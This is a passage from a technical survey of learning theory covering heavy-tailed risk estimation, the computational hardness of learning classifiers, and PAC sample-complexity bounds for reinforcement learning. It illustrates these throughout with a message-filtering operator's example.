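Høgsgaard and Paudice apply this to regression with any continuous loss and weights of limited size. The constants are too large for the theorem to be useful in planning how many examples to collect. With p = 2, v = 1 and ε = 0.01, the theorem requires more than 7 trillion examples, whatever the hypothesis class.

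### Tournaments

Suppose the operator now predicts the cost of each message and uses squared error as the loss. ERM is then sensitive to extreme messages, because squaring magnifies them. Lugosi and Mendelson (2016), in *Risk minimization by median-of-means tournaments*, compare predictors in pairs instead, using a separate third of the sample for each stage:

1. Estimate how far apart each pair of predictors is. If two are too close for a reliable comparison, declare a draw.
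2. For every other pair, compare the average squared errors block by block. The predictor with the lower error in most blocks wins, and any predictor that loses no match qualifies.
3. Apply a second kind of match to the qualifiers, to find one with a low excess risk.

With high probability, the best predictor in the class wins or draws all its matches in the second stage. Any other predictor that qualifies must have drawn with it, and so is close to it. The third stage is needed because a predictor can be close to the best one and still have too high a risk. The method as described requires a convex class, meaning any weighted average of two predictors in the class is also in it.

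For linear regression with d weights and noise of standard deviation σ, Lugosi and Mendelson show that the error bound for ERM is of order (σ/δ) · √(d/m) if the noise is assumed only to have finite variance. Reducing δ from 0.1 to 0.001 makes this bound 100 times larger. The tournament has an error of order σ√(d/m), and its failure probability falls exponentially in d. However, it compares all pairs of predictors and has no known efficient implementation in general.

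### Learning without two-sided concentration

Even ERM does not need every empirical risk to be close to the true risk. Mendelson (2014), in *Learning without Concentration*, shows that for squared error, part of the proof needs only a lower bound. Let f* be the best predictor in a convex class and f another member. The difference between their squared errors on a message with cost y is

(f − f*)² + 2(f* − y)(f − f*).

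ERM returns a predictor for which the sample average of this expression is at most zero. It therefore cannot return any f far from f* if, for every such f, the first term has a large average that the second cannot cancel. Extreme values in the first term can only help, because they raise its average.

In one of Mendelson's examples, a quantity Z equals 20 with probability 1 in 10,000 and 1 otherwise, so the mean of Z² is about 1.04. A sample of 100 has about a 1% chance of containing a 20, which would raise the sample average of Z² to at least 4.99. But the sample average is never below 1, so it is always more than half the true mean.

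The *small-ball condition* extends this to a whole class. It requires positive constants u and q such that any two predictors in the class differ by at least u times their root-mean-square difference on at least a share q of messages. A limit on fourth moments is enough to guarantee this. For example, if the mean fourth power of every difference is at most ten times the square of its mean square, the condition holds with u = 1/2 and q = 0.056. A large enough sample then contains many messages on which two distant predictors differ substantially, however heavy the tails are.

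The second term still needs to be bounded from both sides. If the costs have heavy tails, this term can bring back the poor dependence on δ that tournaments avoid. The condition also fails for some bounded classes, as *Learning bounded subsets of L_p* (2020) points out. The operator's yes/no filters are an example. One pair of filters may disagree on one message in a million and another pair on one in a billion, so no single q works for all pairs.

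### Regression with infinite variance

*Optimal Linear Regression Without a Variance* (Tajdini, Scarlett and colleagues, 2026) studies linear regression where the noise has a finite moment only of some order p between 1 and 2. The algorithm begins with a rough fit that minimizes absolute errors. It then sets the largest remaining errors to zero and passes the data to a regression method designed for finite variance. It uses the result to correct the fit, and the procedure repeats.

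Removing more of the large errors lowers the variance but introduces more bias. The algorithm sets the threshold from a separate part of the data, so it does not need to know p or the size of the moment. For fixed p and noise level, the error is of order

((d + ln(1/δ))/m)^((p−1)/p),

and Tajdini and colleagues prove a matching lower bound. With p = 1.5, halving the error takes eight times as many examples, compared with four times for finite variance. Estimating each weight separately would multiply the error by √d, or 10 for 100 weights, whereas here the factor is the cube root of d, or 4.6.

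The theorem assumes that the average cost is a linear function of the features and that the features have finite fourth moments. It also requires a minimum sample size that depends on p, so an operator who does not know p can run the algorithm but cannot tell whether the sample is large enough for the guarantee to hold.

### Clipping

A simpler remedy is to *clip* the loss at a level c, counting every larger loss as c. The clipped loss is bounded, so all the earlier theorems apply to it. But they then limit only the clipped risk, and the true risk is

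E[X] = E[min(X, c)] + E[max(X − c, 0)].

The second term is the part of the tail that clipping removed. In the fraud example, clipping at £1,000 reduces the risk from £1 to £0.001, so the second term makes up 99.9% of the original risk.

Clipping can also reverse the ranking of two filters. Suppose one filter costs £1 on every message, and another costs £1,000,000 on one message in 100,000 and nothing otherwise. Their true risks are £1 and £10, but after clipping at £1,000 they are £1 and £0.01, so ERM on the clipped loss tends to select the second filter, which is worse. If an insurer pays everything above £1,000, the clipped loss is the operator's real loss, and the second filter is better for the operator.

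A guarantee for the original loss requires a limit on how much of the risk clipping removes. If the mean of X² is at most v, clipping at c removes at most v/(4c). With v = 1, clipping at 50 removes at most 0.005. By Bernstein's inequality, about 659,000 messages are enough to estimate the clipped risk to within another 0.005, which gives the operator's total of 0.01. In the fraud example v is a million, so limiting the removed part to £0.25 by this formula requires clipping at £1,000,000, which leaves every loss unchanged.

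The *trimmed mean* takes its clipping levels from the data. In the version that Lugosi and Mendelson analyse, one half of the sample sets the levels, and the estimator clips the losses in the other half to those levels and averages them. For δ = 0.001, the levels are roughly the 48th largest and 48th smallest values in the first half, whatever the sample size. The method needs only a finite variance, but its error bound depends on σ, as with the median of means.

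### Why a sample cannot confirm the tail

Every guarantee in this section depends on a limit that the operator has to know, such as s, σ or v, and cannot estimate from the same sample without a further assumption. Suppose any distribution of losses is changed so that, with probability 0.001/m, a message costs a huge amount K instead. A sample of m messages has at least a 99.9% chance of being unaffected, so no test on it can reliably detect the change. But the change adds about 0.001 · K/m to the true risk, and K can be arbitrarily large. For the 152,000 messages in Catoni's bound, a K of £152 million adds £1 per message.

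Catoni draws the same conclusion about confidence intervals. If the variance is finite but unknown, an estimator can adapt to it and its error has a bound, but nobody can compute that bound from the data. A known limit on the *kurtosis*, the fourth central moment divided by the square of the variance, would make the bound computable. That limit is itself an assumption about the tail and has to come from outside the sample, for example from a contract that caps the cost of a single message.

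A sample can still provide evidence against an assumption. If the operator has assumed a mean near £2 and a standard deviation of at most £1, then by Chebyshev's inequality the probability of a loss of £700 or more is at most about one in 487,000. Finding such a loss among 15 messages would be a strong reason to abandon the assumption, though its absence would be no reason to trust it.

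## When learning is possible but takes too long to compute

If some linear filter with 32 bits per parameter is perfect, 222,498 messages are enough for the operator. But a computer that tested all 10^963 filters on those messages, at a billion billion filters per second, could take 10^945 seconds. A much faster method exists for linear filters. For many other classes, nobody has found one, and there is evidence that none exists.

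An algorithm learns a class *efficiently* if its running time grows at most polynomially in the number of features n, in 1/ε and in 1/δ. Valiant built this requirement into his 1984 definition of learnability. Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, also requires the returned predictor to be fast to evaluate. Otherwise a learner could return the raw sample with instructions to do the slow search whenever a message arrives.

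Without a time limit, very rich classes are learnable from modest samples. Suppose the class contains every filter that a circuit of 10,000 logic gates can compute from 99 yes/no features. Each gate takes 30 bits to describe, 14 for each of its two inputs and 2 for its type. The finite-class formula then gives a sample size of 20.8 million messages in the realizable case, but no known method finds a fitting circuit in a reasonable time.

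The computationally hard task may be minimizing empirical risk, returning an accurate member of the class (proper learning), or predicting accurately by any means. The first two are about equally hard. Anyone with a fast proper learner can run it on random draws from the sample of m examples, with the error tolerance ε below 1/m, and it will probably return a member of the class with the lowest empirical risk. Predicting accurately by any means can be much easier than either.

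### Three lists of conditions

Suppose a filter has three lists of conditions on yes/no features and flags a message that meets every condition on at least one list. Logicians call this kind of rule a *3-term DNF formula*. With 99 features there are at most 3^297 such filters, so 33,320 messages are enough in the realizable case.

Leonard Pitt and Valiant showed in the 1980s that no efficient proper learner exists for this class unless NP = RP. NP contains the yes/no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, and RP contains those that a fast randomized algorithm can solve. Most researchers believe the two differ.

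The proof that Servedio sketches uses the problem of colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no two linked points match. No fast method for this is known, and one would give a fast method for every problem in NP. The proof turns the network into messages with one feature per point:

- For each point, a harmful message has "no" for that point's feature and "yes" for all others.
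- For each link, a harmless message has "no" for the two linked points and "yes" for all others.

Given a valid colouring, we can build a red list that requires "yes" for every point that is not red, and build the other two lists the same way. The message for a red point meets the red list. The message for a link would meet it only if both linked points were red, which cannot happen in a valid colouring. Conversely, if three lists label all the messages correctly, we can colour each point by a list that its message meets. Two linked points cannot share a list, because their link's message would then meet it too.

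A network of 99 points and 200 links gives 299 equally likely messages. With ε = 1/300, a proper learner must label all of them correctly if some hypothesis in its class does, because even one mistake would be an error rate of 1/299. Whether it succeeds shows, with high probability, whether a colouring exists.

An improper learner avoids the problem by writing the filter in a different form. For example, a filter might have two lists, "has a link and comes from a new account" and "is all in capitals". A message meets at least one of them exactly when it satisfies two requirements: it has a link or is all in capitals, and it comes from a new account or is all in capitals. With three lists, there is one requirement for each way of picking one condition from every list. Each requirement has up to three alternatives, so the rewritten filter is a *3-CNF formula*.

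With 99 features there are 1,274,394 possible requirements of this kind. The learner starts with all of them and deletes any that a harmful message in the sample fails. It never deletes a requirement of the true filter, so its filter makes no mistakes on the sample. Because the class of 3-CNF formulas is much larger, the finite-class formula now gives a sample size of 88.3 million messages. The learner needs about 10^14 simple checks, which take roughly 31 hours at a billion per second.

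Letting the learner use more lists does not help in the same way. Servedio cites a result that, unless NP = RP, no efficient learner can reach even 51% accuracy on filters with two lists if it must return a filter with at most 100 lists.

### Linear filters with noisy labels

If some linear filter is perfect, the operator can find one that fits the sample by solving a system of linear inequalities, one for each message. *Linear programming* does this in polynomial time, so 280,000 messages pose no difficulty.

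If no linear filter fits every message, the inequalities have no common solution, and the operator has to violate as few as possible. Linear programming does not determine which ones to violate. If the best filter errs on 30 of 1,000 messages, there are about 10^57 sets of 30 messages to consider.

No search method can avoid this long computation in general unless P = NP, which would mean that every problem with quickly checkable solutions is also quick to solve. Servedio reports that, if P ≠ NP, no efficient algorithm can always find a linear filter that is right on 51% of a data set, even when some linear filter is right on 99%. Flagging everything or flagging nothing, whichever is right more often, already achieves at least 50%. *Agnostic Learning of Monomials by Halfspaces is Hard* (2010) proves the same kind of result when a single list of conditions explains nearly all the labels.

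These theorems cover only learners that return linear filters. *Complexity Theoretic Limitations on Learning Halfspaces* (2015) extends the hardness to every efficient learner, but from a stronger assumption. The assumption concerns large random systems of equations, each stating whether the sum of K yes/no unknowns is odd or even. The paper assumes that no fast algorithm can tell such a system from one in which some assignment satisfies nearly all the equations. If so, every efficient learner fails to do noticeably better than guessing on at least one distribution where some linear filter is right 99% of the time.

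*Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (2026) shows that agnostic learning remains hard even when the features follow a bell curve and the linear classifiers have no offset. The result assumes that *Learning With Errors*, the problem of recovering a secret from linear equations with small random errors, takes nearly exponential time. *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Smoothed Agnostic Learning* (2026) gives the first lower bounds of their type for an easier task, in which the learner competes only with classifiers that still do well after small random changes to the inputs.

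The difficulty of computing a good filter depends more on the pattern of the noise than on its amount. If every label is flipped independently with probability 10%, efficient algorithms can still learn linear filters, even though the lowest achievable error, L*, is 10%. The hard cases are those in which the errors depend on the message.

The 44.5 million messages from the agnostic formula are still enough for ERM, but no known algorithm is guaranteed to carry out ERM in a reasonable time. Suppose a practical method returns a stored filter with a training error of 4%. Uniform convergence covers every filter in the class, so this filter's true risk is at most 4.5%. But the operator no longer has a guarantee that this risk is close to L*, because another linear filter might err on only 1%.

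### Learning to decrypt

Michael Kearns and Valiant used public-key cryptography to show that, for some classes, no predictor of any form can be learned efficiently. In a toy version of one such system, anyone can encrypt a number by cubing it and taking the remainder after division by 55. The number 7 becomes 13, because its cube, 343, leaves a remainder of 13. To decrypt, the key's owner raises 13 to the 27th power and again takes the remainder, which gives 7. Working out the exponent 27 requires the factors of 55, which are easy to find here but not when each has hundreds of digits.

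An eavesdropper can encrypt any number she chooses to get an example of correct decryption, such as "13 decrypts to 7". If an efficient algorithm could learn decryption from such examples, she could generate as many as it needed and then read other people's messages. So if the system is secure, no efficient algorithm can learn decryption, whatever form its predictor takes.

The obstacle is computing time, not a shortage of data. If the public number has 2,048 binary digits, there are fewer than 2^2048 possible rules for any one digit of the decrypted number. By the finite-class formula, 142,648 examples are enough to learn that digit with ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001.

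Kearns and Valiant then made the hard function simpler by giving the learner extra inputs, obtained by repeatedly squaring the encrypted number. For 13, the list is 13, 4, 16, 36 and 31, all remainders after division by 55. Since 27 = 1 + 2 + 8 + 16, decryption now only requires multiplying 13, 4, 36 and 31, which a much simpler circuit can do. Learning is no easier, because the eavesdropper could have computed the squares herself.

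In this way they proved, under assumptions about factoring and related problems, that several modest classes cannot be learned efficiently. One is the class of networks of majority gates with a fixed number of layers. A majority gate is a threshold unit with equal weights, so this class includes some small neural networks.

### Two filters at once

Suppose the operator flags a message only if two linear filters both flag it. The flagged region is an *intersection of halfspaces*, and the combined filter is a small threshold network with one hidden layer. Using two filters at most squares the number of possible labellings, so about 602,000 messages are enough in the realizable case. That is roughly twice as many as for one filter, but the computation is far harder.

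| Number of linear filters | Efficient learners ruled out | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Proper | P ≠ NP |
| Any number that grows with n | All | Certain simple pseudorandom generators are secure |
| Growing faster than log n | All | Random K-SAT formulas are hard to refute |
| n^c, for any fixed c > 0 | All | A shortest-vector problem on lattices is hard to approximate |

A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random string into a longer one that no fast algorithm can distinguish from a truly random string. A K-SAT formula is a list of logical requirements, each with K alternatives. A long random list almost certainly has no solution, and the assumption is that no fast algorithm can distinguish such lists from solvable ones. A lattice is a regular grid of points, and the problem in the table is to find a very short step between grid points in many dimensions.

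Zhao notes that such a lower bound is only as strong as its cryptographic assumption. *From average case complexity to improper learning complexity* (2013) proved that several classes are hard to learn if a new assumption about random logical problems holds, but other researchers soon refuted that assumption with a fast algorithm. Later work reached many of the same conclusions from more standard assumptions.

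No result in the table rules out efficient improper learning for exactly two filters. The problem is difficult because at least one filter answers "harmless" on every harmless message, but the learner cannot tell which. *Learning Functions of Halfspaces* (Alman, Patel and Servedio, 2026) gives the first algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than exponentially in n. The algorithm picks a random direction in feature space and looks only at messages far along it. If that direction aligns well enough with the first filter, the filter gives nearly all these messages the same answer. If the answer is "harmful", only the second filter matters for these messages, and linear programming can find it. If the answer is "harmless", the learner predicts "harmless" for them.

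Elsewhere the learner predicts the more common label. This predictor is only slightly better than guessing, but a standard technique called *boosting* combines many such weak predictors into an accurate one. A random direction is good enough only about once in 2^√n attempts, so the running time is also about 2^√n, ignoring logarithms in the exponent.

Their algorithm's running time grows doubly exponentially with the number of filters k. *Tight Bounds for Learning Polyhedra with a Margin* (Patel, 2026) reduces this to roughly exp(√(n · log k)) if no message lies too close to any filter's boundary.

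### Parities

A *parity* filter flags a message if an odd number of the yes/no features in a hidden subset are "yes". With 99 features there are 2^99 parities, and 7,553 messages are enough to learn the filter in the realizable case. Each message gives a linear equation in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, and Gaussian elimination, which adds equations together to remove unknowns, solves the system quickly.

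This method fails when labels are noisy, because adding equations together also combines their errors. If each label is wrong with probability 10%, the sum of 50 equations is correct with probability 1/2 + 0.8^50/2, or about 50.0007%. The fastest known algorithm for noisy parities, by Blum, Kalai and Wasserman, takes time 2^(O(n/log n)), and researchers commonly believe that no polynomial-time algorithm exists. If the hidden subset has only k features, *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* (2025) gives the best known running time as n^(ck) with c below 1, which is faster than trying every subset.

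Kearns explained why many other algorithms tolerate noise. In his *statistical query* model, the learner names a property of labelled messages and receives the fraction that have it, to within a tolerance τ, without seeing individual examples. Any class that is efficiently learnable in this way is also efficiently learnable from examples with randomly flipped labels, because the learner can correct the fractions for the noise.

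Parities are not learnable in this way. If all combinations of features are equally common, any two different parities agree on exactly half of the messages, so they are uncorrelated. Parseval's identity then implies that, for any yes/no property a learner asks about, the share of messages with that property is within τ of its value under random labels for all but at most 1/(4τ²) parities. The random-label value is therefore an allowed answer for all the remaining parities, and it rules none of them out. With τ = 0.001, each query answered this way eliminates at most 250,000 parities, so eliminating half of the 2^99 parities takes more than 10^24 queries. This bound needs no unproven assumption, but it applies only to learners that use statistical queries.

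### When more data saves time

A *statistical-computational gap* is a range of sample sizes where a slow algorithm succeeds but no efficient one does. *Computational Complexity of Statistics* (2025) calls this the "possible-but-hard" regime and notes that "hard" is usually more difficult to establish than "possible".

Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness*, construct a class with VC dimension 1 that has such a gap. Each input specifies a position and a logical puzzle with n unknowns. Each filter in the class has its own puzzle. If an input specifies that puzzle, the filter labels it with the digit at the given position in an error-correcting encoding of the puzzle's solution. It labels all other inputs 0.

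A slow learner needs only one example with the label 1. That example identifies the puzzle, which the learner solves by trying all 2^n possibilities. If no such example appears, the learner always predicts 0. So 688 examples are enough for ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, however large n is. A fast learner can instead collect a number of examples proportional to n, by which point it has seen most of the solution's digits.

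A fast learner that needed far fewer examples would give a fast way to solve puzzles. With s examples, a puzzle-solver could try every possible labeling, of which there are at most 2^s, run the learner on each, and check whether the resulting predictor encodes a solution. Blanc and colleagues assume the *randomized exponential time hypothesis*, roughly that no randomized algorithm solves all such puzzles in much less than exponential time. Under this assumption, any learner that uses fewer examples than a certain fixed fraction of n needs exponential time. The result also holds for improper learners, for which earlier hardness proofs needed cryptographic or average-case assumptions.

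### The cost of the optimal votes

The voting learners that achieve the optimal sample complexity in the realizable case call ERM many times. *Efficient Optimal PAC Learning* (Høgsgaard, 2025) compares how much computation they require. For 10 million messages and δ = 0.001, Hanneke's method trains about 350,000 filters on 6.7 million messages each, while Larsen's bagging trains 427 filters on at least 200,000 messages each.

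Høgsgaard's own learner needs only 550d messages in each call, or 55,000 for linear filters, and uses boosting to combine the results. If each call and each evaluation of a filter takes a fixed amount of time, the total training time is nearly proportional to m. The time saved depends on the sample size, because bagging may use training sets of 0.02m messages, which are smaller than 55,000 whenever m is below 2.75 million. It also depends on the method used to find each filter. With the perceptron, Høgsgaard gives a distribution on which bagging takes time at least proportional to m² with probability at least one half, while the new learner takes time proportional to m up to logarithmic factors.

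All these methods require ERM to be feasible. It is feasible for linear filters when one of them is perfect, but for filters with three lists of conditions, each call to ERM would require solving the problem that Pitt and Valiant showed to be hard.

### Why large networks train anyway

Gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks, repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that most reduces the loss. It routinely fits networks far larger than those in the hardness theorems. This is consistent with the theorems, under which every efficient learner fails on some distribution, because the operator's traffic may be nothing like that distribution. The theorems also describe how running time grows with n, so they do not imply that 99 features are too many.

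*Samplability makes learning easier* (2025) argues that the PAC model's lower bounds may be too pessimistic because the hard distributions may themselves be hard to find, in which case they would arguably not arise in practice. *Learning with Shallow Neural Networks on Cluster-Structured Features* (2026) gives an example of favourable data. If the features fall into a fixed number N of clusters and the label depends on one hidden value per cluster, a two-layer network can learn from a number of examples that grows only as a power of the logarithm of the number of features. The network in the proof has about 2^N hidden units, so the result depends on N being small.

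Gradient descent can also fail on ordinary inputs. *Quantum advantage for learning shallow neural networks with natural data distributions* (2025) covers a single neuron with periodic output. Gradient methods can need exponentially many examples to learn it when the inputs are normally distributed.

A gradient is an average over examples, so researchers often take statistical-query lower bounds as evidence of what gradient descent cannot learn. Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries*, point out that this inference is only a heuristic, citing a network that learns parities when trained with stochastic gradient descent, which uses a few examples at a time. The network's design is extremely unnatural because it makes training imitate Gaussian elimination.

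The only way for an operator to find out whether gradient descent works on the actual traffic is therefore to try it and test the network on fresh messages. The usual 38,005 messages are enough for the test, no matter how hard the class is to learn in the worst case.

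## Guarantees for agents that learn by acting

In the guarantees so far, the training examples do not depend on what the learner does. Suppose the operator now wants software that decides whether to send an account a warning, hide its messages or suspend it for a day. Each decision affects what the account's owner does next, and the software observes only the consequences of the action it took. If it never suspends new accounts, it has no data on how they respond to suspension. The examples are no longer i.i.d., because the learner's own choices help determine them.

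In *reinforcement learning*, the learner, called an *agent*, learns from the consequences of its actions. In *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning*, Kakade (2003) asks how much data an agent must collect, and considers this question harder than its counterpart in supervised learning.

### States, actions and value

The standard model is a *Markov decision process* (MDP). At each step the agent is in one of S *states* and chooses one of A *actions*. It then receives a *reward* between 0 and 1 and moves to another state or stays where it is. The probabilities of each reward and next state depend only on the current state and action. Suppose the operator sorts accounts into 100 states by age, recent complaints and current restrictions, and allows 10 actions. There are then 1,000 state–action pairs, each with its own unknown probabilities.

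A *policy* π is a rule for choosing actions. Its *value* in state s is

V^π(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ],

where rₜ is the reward after t more steps. The *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward 69 steps away counts half as much as an immediate one, and no value can exceed 1/(1 − γ), or 100. V* is the highest value that any policy attains, and ε is now the permitted shortfall from V*. An ε of 0.1 is a strict target here, equivalent to losing 0.001 of reward at every step.

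### Learning from a simulator

The easiest case is an agent with a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action the agent chooses. The agent's mistakes affect no one, and the examples for each state-action pair are again i.i.d. The *plug-in* method queries every pair equally often, treats the observed frequencies as the true probabilities, and computes the best policy for the resulting model.

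Small errors in these frequencies matter because their effects build up over many steps. *PAC Bounds for Discounted MDPs* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2012) shows this with an example similar to this one. An active account pays a reward of 1 each day and then either stays active, with probability 0.99, or closes permanently and pays nothing more. Its value is about 50, and an error of 0.00004 in the probability changes that value by 0.1. Reducing the standard deviation of the observed frequency to 0.00004 takes about 6.2 million queries for this one pair.

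A calculation that allowed for the largest possible variance would give 156 million. Using the actual variance, through Bernstein's inequality, reduces the dependence on the discount factor from 1/(1 − γ)⁴ to 1/(1 − γ)³. Gheshlaghi Azar, Munos and Kappen (2013), in *Minimax PAC bounds on the sample complexity of reinforcement learning*, thereby obtained an upper bound of order

SA · ln(SA/δ) / ((1 − γ)³ε²)

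on the number of queries. For the operator, SA/((1 − γ)³ε²) is 1,000/(0.000001 × 0.01), or 10¹¹, before constants and the logarithm.

Their bound for finding a policy, as opposed to estimating values, held only for small ε. They also published a matching lower bound, but *Bellman Residual Bracketing* (Zurek and Chen, 2026) reports gaps in its proof. One step assumes that the estimate for one pair need not depend on samples from other pairs, although the pairs in the hard examples share an unknown parameter. Zurek and Chen prove the upper bound for every meaningful ε, and a lower bound of the same order for learners that fix the number of queries per pair in advance.

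The main difficulty in proving the upper bound is that the model's estimated values depend on all the samples, including those for the pair whose error the proof must bound. Earlier proofs discarded the samples for one state and gave that state an invented value u. The right u depends on the discarded samples, so these proofs checked a grid of possible values, which added to the logarithm. Zurek and Chen express the error as a quantity that increases with u. Its size at the right u therefore lies between its sizes at two endpoints, so they need to check only those two.

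The constants in the upper and lower bounds still differ greatly. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.001, the explicit formulas give 2.3 · 10¹⁵ queries as sufficient and about 17 million as necessary.

### Exploring in episodes

Without a simulator, the agent has to reach a state before it can test an action there. In the *episodic* setting, it returns to a starting state after a fixed number of steps. After enough episodes it must, with probability at least 1 − δ, output a policy whose value from the start is within ε of the best. The guarantee covers only that final policy, not the agent's performance while exploring.

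An agent that explores at random may almost never find a reward. Suppose it questions a suspected fraudster in ten stages, with ten possible questions at each. One question leads to the next stage, the other nine end the conversation, and only the last stage gives a reward. Choosing questions at random succeeds on average once in 10 billion conversations. If each question always gets the same response, an agent that remembers what it has tried and heads for an untried question each time needs at most 1,000 steps to find the reward. With a simulator, it could query the last stage directly.

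Claude-Nicolas Fiechter proved in 1994 that an agent can learn a near-optimal policy in a polynomial number of steps if it can reset itself to a starting state. Kearns and Singh removed the need for resets in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2002).

### Counting the bad steps

An agent that learns while in use may never have a separate training phase. Kakade's *sample complexity of exploration* therefore counts the steps on which the agent does badly, whenever they occur. Step t is bad if

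V^(Aₜ)(sₜ) < V*(sₜ) − ε,

where sₜ is the current state and Aₜ is everything the agent would do from then on, including any further learning. An algorithm is *PAC-MDP* if, with probability at least 1 − δ, its number of bad steps is at most a polynomial in S, A, 1/ε, 1/δ and 1/(1 − γ).

The best-known example is R-MAX, from Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002), in *R-MAX*. Its name comes from its initial assumption that every action in every state pays the maximum reward. Strehl, Li and Littman (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, analyse a version that works as follows:

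1. Give every state–action pair the highest possible value, here 100.
2. In each state, take the action with the highest estimated value, and record the reward and the next state.
3. When a pair has m visits, call it known and replace its assumed value with the observed average reward and frequencies.
4. Recompute the best policy for the whole model, in which all unknown pairs still have a value of 100.
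5. Continue from step 2, ignoring any further data on known pairs.

The agent needs no separate instruction to explore. If a promising unknown action is 20 steps away, the model makes the journey look worthwhile.

### Why R-MAX works

The *simulation lemma* shows how accurate the known pairs must be. Let Δ be the largest difference between a policy's value in the model and in reality. Suppose average rewards differ by at most α, and the absolute differences between next-state probabilities add up to at most τ. The next state's expected value then differs by at most τ/2 times the largest possible value, V_max. All later differences are at most Δ, discounted by one step, so

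Δ ≤ α + γτV_max/2 + γΔ, and therefore Δ ≤ (α + γτV_max/2)/(1 − γ).

If the rewards are exact, Δ is at most 4,950τ for the operator. Keeping Δ to 0.1 requires a τ of about 0.00002, which takes about 4 · 10¹¹ visits to each pair by the concentration formula that Strehl and colleagues use.

These visits are not necessarily independent, because early outcomes can affect whether the agent returns to a pair. But we can imagine that each pair has its own list of random outcomes, written in advance, and that each visit reveals the next entry. The first m entries are independent no matter when the agent reads them, and R-MAX uses only those m.

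The rest of the proof is a counting argument. R-MAX's model assigns the highest possible value to every unknown state-action pair, so its predicted value is at least V*, apart from estimation error. If the agent stays among known pairs, it achieves nearly that predicted value, so its behaviour is near-optimal. It can do much worse only if it has a substantial chance of reaching an unknown pair soon.

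In the operator's case, "soon" means within about 691 steps, after which the remaining discounted reward is at most 0.1. "Substantial" means a probability of at least ε/(2V_max), or 0.0005. Below that, unknown pairs reduce the value by at most 0.1. Above it, every stretch of 691 steps has at least a 0.0005 chance of adding a visit to an unknown pair. Each pair is unknown for only m visits, so there can be at most SAm such visits in total. Up to logarithms and constants, the number of bad steps is therefore at most

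SAm · V_max / (ε(1 − γ)).

The required m is of order S/(ε²(1 − γ)⁴), which gives a bound of order S²A/(ε³(1 − γ)⁶). The errors allowed for the model, the cut-off at 691 steps and the unknown pairs add up, so the full proof starts with a smaller ε to meet the final target.

### How many bad steps?

The table compares upper bounds on the number of bad steps for S = 100, A = 10, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Delayed Q-learning stores one estimate per state-action pair instead of a full model. Lattimore and Hutter use a version of UCRL, an algorithm that acts on the most favourable model still compatible with the data.

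| Algorithm | Order of the bound | Operator's example |
|---|---|---|
| R-MAX | S²A/(ε³(1 − γ)⁶) | 10²⁰ |
| Delayed Q-learning | SA/(ε⁴(1 − γ)⁸) | 10²³ |
| UCRL, at most two next states per pair | SA/(ε²(1 − γ)³) | 10¹¹ |
| UCRL, general case | S²A/(ε²(1 − γ)³) | 10¹³ |

At a million steps a day, 10¹¹ steps take about 274 years. Strehl and colleagues acknowledge that such worst-case bounds can be too conservative for MDPs encountered in practice.

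Lattimore and Hutter also prove a lower bound of order SA/(ε²(1 − γ)³) that holds for every policy. In their hard example, the agent waits in one state for about 1/(1 − γ) steps and then chooses an action. Most actions lead to a rewarding state or an unrewarding one with equal probability, but one action has a slightly better chance of reaching the rewarding state, 51.6% with the operator's numbers. Finding that action is the biased-coin problem again and takes on the order of A/(ε²(1 − γ)²) wrong choices.

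The last factor of 1/(1 − γ) comes from the waiting. An agent that will choose wrongly already has a low value while it waits, so each of those 100 or so steps counts as bad, even though its actions then have no effect.

The same definition can also count very few bad steps even when the damage is great. The basic guarantee has two other limits. It uses a fixed ε, and it depends on the number of states.

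### Every accuracy at once

R-MAX takes ε as an input and stops learning about a state-action pair after a fixed number of visits, m. If ε is 0.1, it may therefore remain 0.1 below the optimum forever. A common alternative guarantee limits *regret*, the total reward lost compared with the best policy. But regret can grow slowly even if serious mistakes never stop, as long as they become rarer.

*Unifying PAC and Regret* (2017) introduces a stronger criterion, *Uniform-PAC*, for episodic learning. With probability at least 1 − δ, the number of episodes that fall short by more than ε must stay below a polynomial bound for every ε at once. If that bound is C/ε², with C constant, the total loss over T episodes is at most 2√(CT). This follows from integrating over ε the number of episodes whose loss exceeds ε, which is at most the smaller of T and C/ε². The average loss per episode therefore tends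 to zero, and losses above any fixed ε > 0 eventually stop.

The paper's algorithm, UBEV, was the first to have both a PAC guarantee and regret that grows more slowly than the number of episodes. The criterion also covers one-step decisions but does not apply directly to a process that never restarts.

### Too many states to count

If the operator described each account by 99 yes/no features, there would be 2⁹⁹ states, and a bound proportional to S would be useless. One remedy is to assume that each feature depends on only a few others. Suppose an account has 20 yes/no features, and the next value of each depends on the action and at most three current features. If the agent knows which three, it has to estimate at most 20 × 8 × 10 = 1,600 probabilities, one for each combination of a feature, the values of the three features it depends on, and an action. Without this structure, it would have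 to estimate a distribution for each of about 10 million state-action pairs. Strehl and colleagues note that such *factored* MDPs allow an exponential reduction in sample complexity. *Reinforcement learning sample complexity analysis* points out that computing a good policy from the estimates can still be very hard.

*Function approximation* uses a class of functions to predict rewards or values from features, so experience in one state also provides information about others. A structural dimension of the class then replaces the number of states in the guarantee. One example is the *eluder dimension*, which in its simplest form is the length of the longest sequence of inputs such that, for each input, two functions in the class agree on all earlier inputs but disagree on that one.

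This limits mistakes when each decision stands alone and rewards have no noise. The agent keeps every reward function that fits its experience and chooses the action with the highest reward that any of them predicts. If that action is worse than the best one, the function that predicted the highest reward was wrong about it. That function and the true one agreed on all earlier inputs, so the new input extends a sequence of the kind in the definition. The number of mistakes is therefore at most the eluder dimension.

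The eluder dimension is 1,000 for a table with a separate reward for each of 1,000 state-action pairs. For linear functions with 100 parameters it is 100, however many states there are. A finite VC dimension does not guarantee a finite eluder dimension. Cut-offs on a real-valued feature have VC dimension 1, but their eluder dimension is infinite because every new input can lie below all the earlier ones.

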